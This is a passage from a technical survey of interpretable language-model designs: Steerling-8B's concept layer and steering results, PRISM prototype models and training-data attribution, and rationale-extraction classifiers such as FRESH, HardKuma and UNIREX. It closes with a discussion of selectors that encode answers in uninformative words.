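The final step was the least accurate. A language model rated each concept's relevance to its passage from 1 to 5. Concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, while those assigned by the smaller model averaged 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from the smaller model's labels. Guide Labs counted a score of 2 as a success, though it means only that the concept is minimally present.

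A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs also ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, about three of the nine participants saw a list of words that were unusually common in passages labeled with that concept, but not the concept's name. They judged the words to form a recognizable concept in 55 percent of responses, a borderline one in 27 percent and an incoherent one in 17 percent.

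Eight participants then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know who had written each name.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| A person who had seen only the word list | 3.50 |
| Another concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The names are evidently not arbitrary, and they are at least as good as the ones people wrote. But the study examined the training labels, not activations from Steerling-8B, so it can't show that a unit called "birthdays" responds to birthdays. In the first part, participants also found no clear theme in the passages in a substantial minority of cases, and a good name is of little use in those cases.

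### Steering Steerling-8B and its side effects

Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state in a series of layers before the concept layer, at every token the model has yet to fill in. The more obvious method would be to change the concept's activation in the concept layer itself. Because the added vector passes through the rest of the transformer, its effect can no longer be predicted from the exact arithmetic of the logits. The method resembles ordinary steering with a vector found after training, except that the vector is one of the model's own parameters.

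*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a test on 72 randomly chosen concepts, a fairer sample than the hand-picked topics in the codebook experiments. A language model rated the steered texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
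|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After second training run, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt, but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers steered. The researchers concluded that the model could not respond to an added vector because its training had never included one.

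In the second run, they therefore included four short phases in which they added concept vectors to the hidden states and trained the model to activate the right concept and favour words associated with it. In a smaller comparison that isolated these phases, quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139 and the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244. Useful steering thus needed its own training in addition to a concept layer. Even after the second run, the combined score was no higher than the earlier version had achieved when the concept was described in the prompt.

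Suppressing a concept can also raise the logits of words it had been lowering. In the example with "cake" and "bread", switching off the birthdays concept lowered the logit of "cake" but raised that of "bread". In Steerling-8B, subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Guide Labs now subtracts a concept's contribution only from words whose logits it raises. This removes the direct boost to unrelated words, though their probabilities can still rise when those of other words fall.

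The company describes steering without prompts as impossible in other existing models. The experiments with codebooks, Backpacks and CB-LLM show otherwise.

### Does readability improve with scale?

Guide Labs' most surprising claim is that models with a concept layer become easier to understand as they grow. It trained models of many sizes, with training compute varying by three orders of magnitude, and measured the concept loss, the independence loss, the share of the logits that comes from concepts instead of the leftover term, and concept alignment. For concept alignment, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the words a concept's vector most favours match the concept's name. All four measures improved with more compute, in both diffusion models and models that generate text from left to right.

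The trends also predicted some of Steerling-8B's results. On concept alignment, for example, the small models pointed to 3.87 and Steerling-8B scored 3.77.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this result because it offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity. It also defined most of the measures. Three of the four measures closely follow what it trained the models to do, so their improvement with more compute is less surprising. The fourth, concept alignment, is the most informative because no loss in these experiments trained it directly.

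Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is little evidence by itself that the model predicts concepts well, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In the test of the labelling model, passages had about eight labels each. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same average probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

Some of the improvement with model size may come from having more room for a fixed list of concepts. Every model had the same list, but larger models had hidden states with more dimensions, so the smallest models had to fit tens of thousands of concept vectors into relatively few dimensions. The improvement might shrink if the list grew along with the model.

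More training did not always help either. The independence loss rose sharply in the final third of Steerling-8B's main run. It also rose from 1.546 after the second run to 2.863 after the model had learned to follow instructions. A higher loss means more overlap between known and discovered concepts. Guide Labs describes this second increase as a decrease, but correctly interprets it as more overlap. Concept alignment rose slightly over the same period, from 3.77 to 3.81. The evidence supports a trend across model sizes on these measures, but not the claim that more training generally makes a model more readable.

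### PRISM: prototypes in place of names

Steerling-8B can also show users training passages that resemble its output. Guide Labs does not claim that these passages caused the output. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to connect predictions to training examples more directly. Three of the four authors list Guide Labs as an affiliation.

PRISM borrows from image classifiers that explain a decision by showing similar examples. It uses prototypes instead of named concepts. Each prototype is a learned vector that represents a group of similar hidden states from the training data. The largest PRISM models have 1.6 billion parameters and up to 16,384 prototypes.

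PRISM computes the cosine similarity between the final hidden state $z$ and every prototype $p_i$, and sets negative values to zero. It keeps the largest similarities, usually 16 or 32 of them in the experiments described here, and uses them as weights $a_i$. As in Steerling-8B, a leftover term $r$ covers the rest, and the logits split exactly:

$$z = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,p_i + r, \qquad Wz = \sum_{i\in S} a_i\,(Wp_i) + Wr$$

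Here $S$ is the set of active prototypes and $W$ is the output matrix. Each prototype has a fixed list of scores, $Wp_i$, which PRISM multiplies by a non-negative weight. A codebook layer also chooses its codes by cosine similarity, but it adds them without weighting them and discards the rest of the state.

Two clustering losses keep the prototypes close to hidden states from real text. One pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current training batch, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. In a small model trained on children's stories, these losses raised the average similarity between prototypes and their closest hidden states from 0.18 to 0.99, with almost no change in prediction loss.

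They also made the prototypes easier to interpret. In a sentence about a birthday where the next word was "cake", the prototype that contributed most to the prediction favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" in a model without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" in a model with it.

Ley and colleagues also tried adding prototypes to an already trained model and fine-tuning only its last parts. The model predicted text about as well, but the similarity reached at most 0.47. As in Cruz and Aji's attempt to convert a transformer into a Backpack, adding the structure afterwards was much harder than training it from the start.

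One of their examples splits a prediction into contributions from different prototypes. The text is "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little", and the candidate next words include "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". A prototype for set phrases mainly supports "bit", one for practical actions supports "help" and "fix", and a third supports "love", "care" and "effort". Users can look up the training passages closest to each prototype. In the larger models, another language model named the prototypes after training, so these names need the same caution as those of SAE features.

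### Tracing predictions to training examples

Training data attribution asks which training examples made an output more likely. The direct method would be to remove an example, train the model again and compare, but this is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the answer from gradients:

$$\text{influence} = g_{\text{test}}^{T}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{train}}$$

The two vectors $g$ are the gradients of the loss on the output in question and on the training example. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how changes in different weights interact. For a model with 124 million weights, $H$ has about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

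Ley and colleagues made the problem smaller by considering only changes to the prototypes. Each training token activates just a few prototypes, so they could store a short record for each token in advance and compare new outputs with these records. The clustering losses also help by reducing the overlap between groups of prototypes that are active together, so a simple approximation of $H$ works better.

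On a 124-million-parameter model of children's stories, this method was 470 times faster per query than EK-FAC, a leading approximation for whole models, on the same graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of about 500 times comes from this result. Almost all of the gain comes from the stored records, since the method was only about twice as fast without them. The figure excludes the time needed to create the records, so the method is most useful for tracing many outputs of one model.

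The faster method kept about 80 percent of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in the top 5 percent. Its rankings also overlapped considerably with those of EK-FAC. But EK-FAC is itself an approximation, and Ley and colleagues leave it to future work to check the results by retraining without the selected examples. Their calculation also treats the rest of the network as fixed, so it would miss the influence of a training example that mattered mainly by shaping the layers that decide which prototypes become active.

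### Correcting and suppressing behaviour

Changing the weights of active prototypes can correct wrong answers. In one multiple-choice question, the model had to identify what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb that gives similar light, and it wrongly chose "white light". Ley and colleagues trained a small linear function to adjust the prototypes' contributions. It weakened a prototype for colours and strengthened two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat".

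On four sets of questions, such adjustments raised average accuracy by 2.72 percentage points, compared with 0.32 points for the same procedure with SAE features. About half of PRISM's advantage came from one set, where accuracy rose by 6.39 points, and the SAE did slightly better on another.

They also used prototypes to reduce sexual content. They flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes by searching for keywords among the words each prototype favours. At each step of generation, they subtracted five times the flagged prototypes' contributions from the logits. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, a language model's average rating of sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, while text quality stayed at about 1.0.

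This is the largest steering test of any design described so far, and it shows a large effect with no measurable loss of quality. However, subtracting five times a contribution does more than remove it. An active prototype that had added 1 to a word's logit now lowers it by 4, which steers the model away from the words the prototype favours. Ley and colleagues stress that they did not ban any words, but they had selected the prototypes by those same words. Lowering the keywords' logits directly would therefore be an important comparison, because it would show how much of the effect depends on the prototypes.

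## Selecting part of the text before predicting

Codes, sense vectors and named concepts constrain what a network does after it has read the whole text, but researchers can also constrain what it reads. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits a classifier into two networks. The selector reads the whole text and chooses which words to keep. The predictor receives only those words, called the rationale, and makes the prediction. The training data give the correct answers but don't mark which words matter, so the selector learns which words to keep from how accurate the predictor's outputs are.

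### The objective

The selector computes a probability for each word and draws a mask $z$, in which $z_t$ is 1 if it keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it. In one version it decides on each word independently. In another it takes its earlier choices into account, which helps it pick whole phrases. If $y$ is the correct rating and $\hat{y}(z)$ the predictor's estimate from the words kept, the cost of a mask is

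$$\text{cost}(z) = \big(\hat{y}(z)-y\big)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_t z_t + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

The second term penalizes each word kept, and the third penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases over scattered words. Training minimizes the average objective over the masks the selector draws.

A ten-word beer review reads "The colour is a lovely ruby but it smells faint". The reviewer gave the beer's look five stars, or 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, the penalty is 0.01 for each selected word and 0.02 for each break.

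| Words kept | Predicted rating | Squared error | Cost of words | Cost of breaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| "lovely ruby" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| "colour", "lovely" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| "smells faint" | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The phrase "lovely ruby" has the lowest total loss. If both penalties were five times as large, its loss would rise to 0.31, and keeping nothing and guessing an average rating would give the lowest loss. If both were zero, the loss would not favor dropping anything. Much of the practical difficulty is finding penalties between these extremes.

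Lei and colleagues penalized their model by 0.0002 to 0.0004 for each word it selected and by twice as much for each break in the selection. At 0.0003 per word, selecting all 145 words of an average review adds a penalty of 0.0435, which is five times the average squared error of their network that reads the full text.

### Faithful by construction

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) gives the main argument for this design. The predictor receives only the selected text, called the rationale, so no other word can inform its prediction, however complex the predictor is. For example, a predictor that receives only the word "dull" from a film review cannot judge the review by its length.

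Attention weights don't guarantee that a prediction depends only on the highly weighted words. By the time a transformer weights the vector for "dull" in a review, that vector may contain information from every other word in the review. Highlighting the words with the largest weights can therefore give a false impression of what the model used.

The argument shows which words reached the predictor but, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, not how the predictor used them or why the selector chose them. The selector has also read the entire text, so its choice of words can reveal the answer.

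### Training the two networks together

The predictor trains with ordinary gradients on whatever words it receives. The selector either keeps or drops each word, so Lei and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a noisy method that makes choices that lead to low loss more probable. The selector chose poor rationales during the first few passes through the data, then improved quickly.

The two networks can also hinder each other's training, a problem Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) call interlocking in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. At the start, the selector keeps words more or less at random, and the predictor learns to predict from them. If the predictor adapts too quickly, a better selection may not lower the loss, because the predictor has not learned to use the newly selected words.

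Several researchers tried to train the selector with ordinary gradients. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the Gumbel trick, which adds random noise to the selector's scores so that a smooth function can approximate the random selection. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) introduced HardKuma, which draws each mask value from a distribution between 0 and 1 that often gives exactly 0 or 1, so the selector can still drop a word completely.

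The selector outputs two positive numbers for each word, $a$ and $b$. The method then draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and transforms it in three steps:

$$k = \big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = -0.1 + 1.2\,k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

The first step produces a number between 0 and 1 whose distribution depends on $a$ and $b$. The second stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the third sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With $a$ and $b$ at 0.5, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $t = -0.06$, so $z$ is exactly 0 and the word is removed. A draw of 0.5 gives $z = 0.575$, and a draw of 0.9 gives exactly 1. About 16 percent of draws give 0 and 21 percent give 1.

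All the randomness comes from $u$, which doesn't depend on the selector. A small change in $a$ or $b$ therefore shifts values between 0 and 1 smoothly, and gradients can flow through them. Values at exactly 0 or 1 pass on no gradient, but the selector can still learn from the penalty on length. The probability of a 0 has an exact formula, so the expected number of words kept does too, and training can reduce that number directly.

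This also let Bastings and colleagues specify how much text to keep. During training, the method adjusts the penalty until the selector keeps that amount. When they tried the same with the REINFORCE version, training became unstable, and the selector sometimes kept every word.

One drawback is that some words are only partly selected. When the model classifies a new text, it gives each word a value of 0, 1 or something in between, whichever is most likely, and multiplies the word's vector by that value. The rationale includes a word with a value of 0.1 as well as a word with a value of 1, so a reader who sees only the highlighted words can't tell which value each one had.

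### Early results

Both groups tested their models on beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). For 994 reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences marked for the relevant aspect. The models selected 13 or 14 percent of the words for look and 7 percent for each of the other two aspects, or roughly 10 to 20 words per review.

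| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, highest-weighted words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector trained with REINFORCE | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These results are impressive for selectors trained without any marked sentences. But the test is lenient, because any word in the right sentence counts, even "the", and a selector isn't penalized for leaving out relevant words. The results show that the selectors found the right topic, but not that they found the words expressing the opinion.

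Lei and colleagues had also made the task easier by training on a subset of reviews in which the ratings for different aspects of a beer were less closely related. These ratings usually rise and fall together, which could lead a selector to use praise for the smell to predict the rating for look.

They also used rationales to find similar questions on Ask Ubuntu, a technical help forum. Using about 12 percent of the words, the model scored 54.6 on a ranking measure where 100 is perfect, compared with 53.0 using the full body of each question. They present this as evidence that selection removes irrelevant detail. But the selector could also pick words from the titles, and the titles alone scored 60.0.

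Bastings and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it predicts from only some of the words. The task was to sort single sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. HardKuma scored 45.8 percent while keeping about 40 percent of the words. The REINFORCE version scored 42.2 percent, and a model that read every word scored 47.4 percent. Most of the words HardKuma dropped were neutral.

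HardKuma was also applied to the attention weights of a model that compares two sentences. With only 8.5 percent of the weights above zero, accuracy fell from 86.5 to 85.5 percent.

### FRESH: training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoided joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it to give each word an importance score, based on its attention weights or gradients.
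2. Cut each text down to its highest-scoring words, or to the continuous passage with the highest total score.
3. Train a new classifier on the shortened texts only.

The importance scores don't need to be faithful to the first classifier, because the rationale explains the new classifier. If the scores are poor, the new classifier will be less accurate, but it will still see only the rationale. All three steps use standard training, with no random masks and no penalties to balance.

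The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. For each dataset, it shows the best of four variants of FRESH and the best of two variants of the other methods, all rebuilt on BERT or similar networks.

| Task | Words kept (%) | Full text | FRESH | REINFORCE selector | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
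| Topic of news articles | 20 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
| Questions about a passage | 20 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

FRESH's performance dropped most on single sentences, which average 17 words, so the predictor received only three or four words. Performance hardly dropped on long film reviews, which repeat their verdict many times. The drop was also small on questions about a passage, but this result is less encouraging because the full-text model was not good at that task either.

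FRESH's scores also varied much less with the random starting point. On single sentences, they ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, while the REINFORCE selector's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Both tended to select everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the selected text to the required length before passing it to the predictor, which had not trained on texts cut this way. They also kept part of the BERT network fixed to save computation, and they note that this may cause problems for HardKuma because it sets word vectors to zero. HardKuma's low scores in this comparison are therefore weak evidence against the method as Bastings and colleagues first built it.

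Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 texts from the rationales alone. On film reviews, people were right 92 percent of the time with continuous passages from FRESH, 88 percent with those from the REINFORCE selector and 99 percent with passages that other people had marked. But they were also right 84 percent of the time with random passages of the same length. On questions about a passage, people answered 69 percent correctly with FRESH's rationales, 65 percent with random ones and 87 percent with human ones. Jain and colleagues call the rationales reasonably plausible, which seems generous for the second task.

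### The ERASER benchmark

By 2019, researchers were testing rationales on different datasets with different measures. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and proposed common measures. One group of measures compares a model's rationales with the human ones, which tests plausibility. Two others are meant to test faithfulness. If $m(x)$ is the probability the model gives to its predicted class after reading the text $x$, and $r$ is the rationale, then

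$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability to a review being positive. The probability falls to 30 percent when the rationale is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. A high score is good because it means the prediction depended on those words. With only the rationale, the probability is 85 percent, which gives a sufficiency of 0.05. Despite the name, low sufficiency is better, since it means the other words hardly affected the prediction. For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

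On film reviews, attention weights agreed with human rationales better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280). LIME is a post-hoc method that deletes words at random and measures how the prediction changes. It scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129) and almost the same on sufficiency, so attention was less faithful by the first measure despite agreeing better with the human rationales. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because that measure also works by deleting words. Both measures also test the model on texts with gaps, unlike those it was trained on, so some of the change in its confidence may come from the unfamiliar input.

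DeYoung and colleagues did not compute these two scores for models that select words before predicting. They considered such models inherently faithful, as long as the selector and predictor are independent, and measured only their accuracy and their agreement with people.

The selected text often agreed poorly with the evidence humans chose. When the REINFORCE selector was trained without human rationales, its choices had no overlap with the human evidence on five of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues attribute two of these failures to the training method. Training the selector on human rationales often improved agreement but had little effect on accuracy. On a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, it raised agreement from 0 to 0.234 out of 1, while the F1 score for the answers went from 0.718 to 0.719.

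A simpler pipeline did much better on that dataset. It learned from human examples to pick out evidence sentences, then trained a separate BERT classifier on them. It scored 0.877, about the same as a full-text model (0.870). Its agreement with the human evidence was 0.812, close to the 0.871 agreement between people. On film reviews, however, it scored only 0.860, against 0.970 for full text. Whole sentences are a natural unit of evidence for a factual claim, but less so for an opinion spread over a long review.

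### UNIREX: reading everything and training for the scores

In *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), the classifier reads the full text rather than only the selected words, and a second network, which may share most of the classifier's weights, scores the words. Training combines the usual loss with terms for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with human rationales.

On single sentences from film reviews, one version of UNIREX matched an ordinary classifier's accuracy of 93.8 percent. FRESH scored 78.8 percent in the same experiment. On full reviews, FRESH scored 94.0 percent, close to the 94.3 percent for the same version of UNIREX.

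UNIREX achieves this accuracy by giving up the guarantee that each prediction depends only on the selected words. On the single sentences, its sufficiency score was 0.167, meaning its confidence fell by about 17 percentage points on average when it saw only the words it had ranked highest. FRESH scores exactly 0 because its predictor never sees any other words. Chan and colleagues also train UNIREX on the measures they use to evaluate it. They report an average improvement of 32.9 percent over the strongest competitors, but this figure comes from a combined score that places each method on a scale from the worst to the best in the comparison, so adding another method could change it.

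One of the paper's examples shows why agreement with human rationales is not enough. In "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", a competing model trained on human rationales selected much the same words as people do but classified the sentence as positive.

### Recent work

Brinner and Zarrieß's 2025 model also reads the full text when it classifies. A single network predicts the class and, in the same pass, computes a mask for each possible class, so a text that belongs to two classes can have two different rationales. To train the masks, the method creates two altered copies of the text. One fades out the words outside the rationale by blending their vectors with the vector for empty padding, and the other fades out the rationale in the same way. The network should predict the class correctly from the first copy but not from the second. This training signal changes only the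 masks, so the network is never trained to classify the altered copies.

The masks are also designed to favour longer passages. Each word's weight spreads to its neighbours over a distance that the network learns. Brinner and Zarrieß found the older penalty on breaks in the selection ineffective because, when they increased it, selectors quickly ended up keeping every word or none.

They compared their model with older designs on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology, which the models sorted by the hypothesis each abstract addressed. The three-player design, which Mo Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a network that predicts the answer from the discarded words, and trains the selector to make those predictions fail. A2R adds a second predictor that reads a weighted version of the text instead of a strict selection. Agreement in the table is an F1 score for the overlap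 between the selected words and those people marked.

| Model | Reviews: F1 | Agreement | Comprehensiveness | Biology: F1 | Agreement | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, post-hoc Shapley values | 0.965 | 0.426 | 0.827 | 0.776 | 0.320 | 0.587 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.930 | 0.508 | 0.210 | 0.753 | 0.270 | 0.367 |
| Three-player | 0.955 | 0.465 | 0.354 | 0.703 | 0.286 | 0.472 |
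| A2R | 0.955 | 0.486 | 0.320 | 0.654 | 0.264 | 0.338 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß's model | 0.975 | 0.544 | 0.851 | 0.777 | 0.416 | 0.697 |

The older designs all lost accuracy, by up to 12 points on the harder biology task. The new model's lead over the ordinary classifier on film reviews is about two of the 200 test reviews, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute it to chance variation between training runs.

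The gap in comprehensiveness is large but partly expected. The original objective rewards selecting enough words to predict the answer, not all the relevant ones, and a long review contains many more relevant words than the prediction needs. The new model, like UNIREX, is trained on something very close to the comprehensiveness measure. Brinner and Zarrieß write that their training ensures that the rationales explain the classification, but it only encourages this, because a classifier that reads every word can still rely on words outside the rationale.

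Post-hoc methods may be the closest comparison, since they also explain a classifier that reads the whole text. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, which the same two researchers first published in 2023, searches for the best mask separately for each text, which can take two to three minutes per text with BERT. The newer model produces a mask along with its prediction, and its masks match human rationales more closely, but it takes longer to train than an ordinary classifier.

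Brinner and Zarrieß chose a small classifier partly because they consider large language models notoriously hard to interpret. The argument for faithfulness by construction applies to a predictor of any size, so a large language model could take that role in FRESH and receive only the extracted words. The rationale would probably explain less, however, because such a model can also draw on a lot of information learned in training. Given little more than a film's title, it might recall what critics thought of the film. Generated text would be harder still to explain this way, because the model makes a new prediction at every token and each prediction would need its own rationale.

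## When selected text misleads about the decision

A selector and a predictor can classify every review correctly and still produce useless explanations. Suppose the selector keeps one comma from each positive review and one full stop from each negative one, and the predictor has learned to label a comma "positive". Given "A lovely ruby colour, with a thick head.", the selector keeps the comma and the predictor outputs "positive". The explanation is faithful because the predictor received only the comma, but it doesn't show why the review counts as positive.

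The guarantee covers only the predictor. If we change the review to "An ugly brown colour, with no head.", the selector keeps the full stop and the answer becomes "negative". The words we changed were never in the rationale, but they affected the answer through the selector's choice.

The usual training objective doesn't discourage such a code. With the penalties from the earlier beer review example (0.01 per word and 0.02 per break), keeping a comma in the middle of a sentence adds a penalty of 0.05, while keeping the phrase "lovely ruby" adds 0.06. The code has the lower penalty and predicts at least as well.

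### Looking for codes in trained models

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this failure degeneration. They trained the design of Lei and colleagues on short passages about the look of a beer, letting it select at most three fragments and a fifth of the words. It often selected colours, such as "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that also praised the beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Because most of these passages begin with the colour, Yu, Chang and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". The design was 76.4 percent accurate, compared with 82.3 percent for a model that read every word. The selected colours are only suggestive evidence of such a code, because a beer's colour can also affect how people rate its look.

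Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, searched for codes more systematically. They trained another classifier to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

| Task | Random guessing | REINFORCE selector | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
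| Topic of news articles | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Results of clinical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

They also tried guessing from the length of the selected text and its numbers of capital letters and punctuation marks. For the REINFORCE selector on film reviews, these guesses were right 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent using the same measures from the full text.

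The positions of the selected words clearly carry information about the decision, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor uses it. For instance, negative reviews might tend to put their verdict later than positive ones, in which case a selector that wasn't using position to signal the decision would still choose later words in negative reviews.

### A third network that reads the discarded words

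A selector that keeps only a comma discards all the useful words. The three-player design of Yu and colleagues makes use of this. Its third network, the complement predictor, reads the discarded words, and the selector pays a penalty unless this network does much worse than the main predictor:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{selected}} - L_{\text{discarded}} + h\big)$$

Here the two $L$s are the losses of the two predictors, and $h$ is the required gap between them. With the comma code, both losses can be close to zero, so the penalty is about $h$. If the selector keeps every relevant word, the complement predictor can do no better than chance. With two equally common classes, its loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, and the penalty is zero for any $h$ up to about that value.

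They also tested a selector that receives a full-text classifier's prediction as an extra input. This should help it find relevant words, but it also makes cheating easier because the selector already has an answer to encode. The table shows how accurately networks predicted the rating of a beer's look from the selected words (about eight per review) and from the remaining words.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words (%) | Accuracy from discarded words (%) |
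|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Original design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Original design with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector given the predicted answer | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Selector given the predicted answer, with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Without a complement predictor, the selector that received the answer matched the accuracy of a full-text model (87.1 percent), but the words it discarded were more informative than those left after random selection. This is much better evidence of a code than the colours are, because the selected words revealed the answer even though nearly all the ordinary evidence for it was in the discarded words.

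The complement predictor greatly reduced this problem, but it made little difference when added to the original design. Even in the best case, the discarded words gave 73.2 percent accuracy, compared with 51.3 percent with no words. Two people who saw only the discarded words guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5 percent of the time for the original design and 58.0 percent for the version with both changes.

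*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that the selector can get around this remedy by keeping all the relevant words and adding a signal, such as our comma. The discarded text then contains nothing useful to the complement predictor, but the main predictor can still rely on the comma alone. This makes the explanation more misleading, because the highlighted words now look like good reasons. An experimenter could expose this particular code by replacing "lovely" with "ugly" in the rationale and leaving the comma in place, because the predictor's answer would not change.

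A rationale can also omit much of the relevant text without any code. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a model based on Lei and colleagues' design on film reviews. Removing the model's rationales from the reviews lowered its confidence by only 19 percentage points. The paper's own model compares a review with prototypes and finds the important words afterwards, and removing those words lowered its confidence by 53 points. The comparison favours the paper's model, because its important words were found by removing words and measuring the effect.

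### Decisions made before the selection

An explanation can mislead even when the selected words are relevant and the predictor uses them. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector associates "Iran" with negative reviews, but has learned from human examples to highlight words that express opinions. It predicts "negative" because of "Iran", then sends "disappointed" to the predictor, which also predicts "negative". A reader would think the model had misunderstood a mild complaint. But if the film were about Hawaii, the selector would have chosen something else and the answer would have been "positive".

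They say the model actually predicts first, then selects text, then predicts again. Zheng and colleagues give a similar example in which a hidden classifier reads the whole text, and the selector then picks the three most positive or most negative words to match the classifier's answer. People would probably find these words a very reasonable rationale, but the words would not explain how the classifier reached its answer.

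Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the order explicit with a procedure called predict-select-verify. A classifier first makes a decision from the full text. A selector then searches for words that support the decision, and the same classifier is run on those words alone to check that the decision stays the same. The selector cannot influence the original decision because it runs afterward, and accuracy does not fall. Brinner and Zarrieß's mask search, for classifiers that are already trained, follows a similar order and also searches for words whose removal would weaken the prediction.

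This solves the problem partly by making a weaker claim. The highlighted words are now evidence that the classifier accepts, but not necessarily the evidence that caused its decision. In the film example, "disappointed" could pass the check even if "Iran" had caused the decision. Many other selections could pass too, so Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking why the model chose one class over another. In one of their examples, a classifier filed a business story about a fault in Siemens phones under science and technology. It classified the story correctly without the headline, but adding any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought back the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg don't measure whether such examples help people.

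Zheng and colleagues object that this procedure tests the classifier on texts with missing words, where its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipated this objection by also training the classifier on randomly shortened texts. Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selection before prediction and require a selector that people can understand.

### What separate training solves

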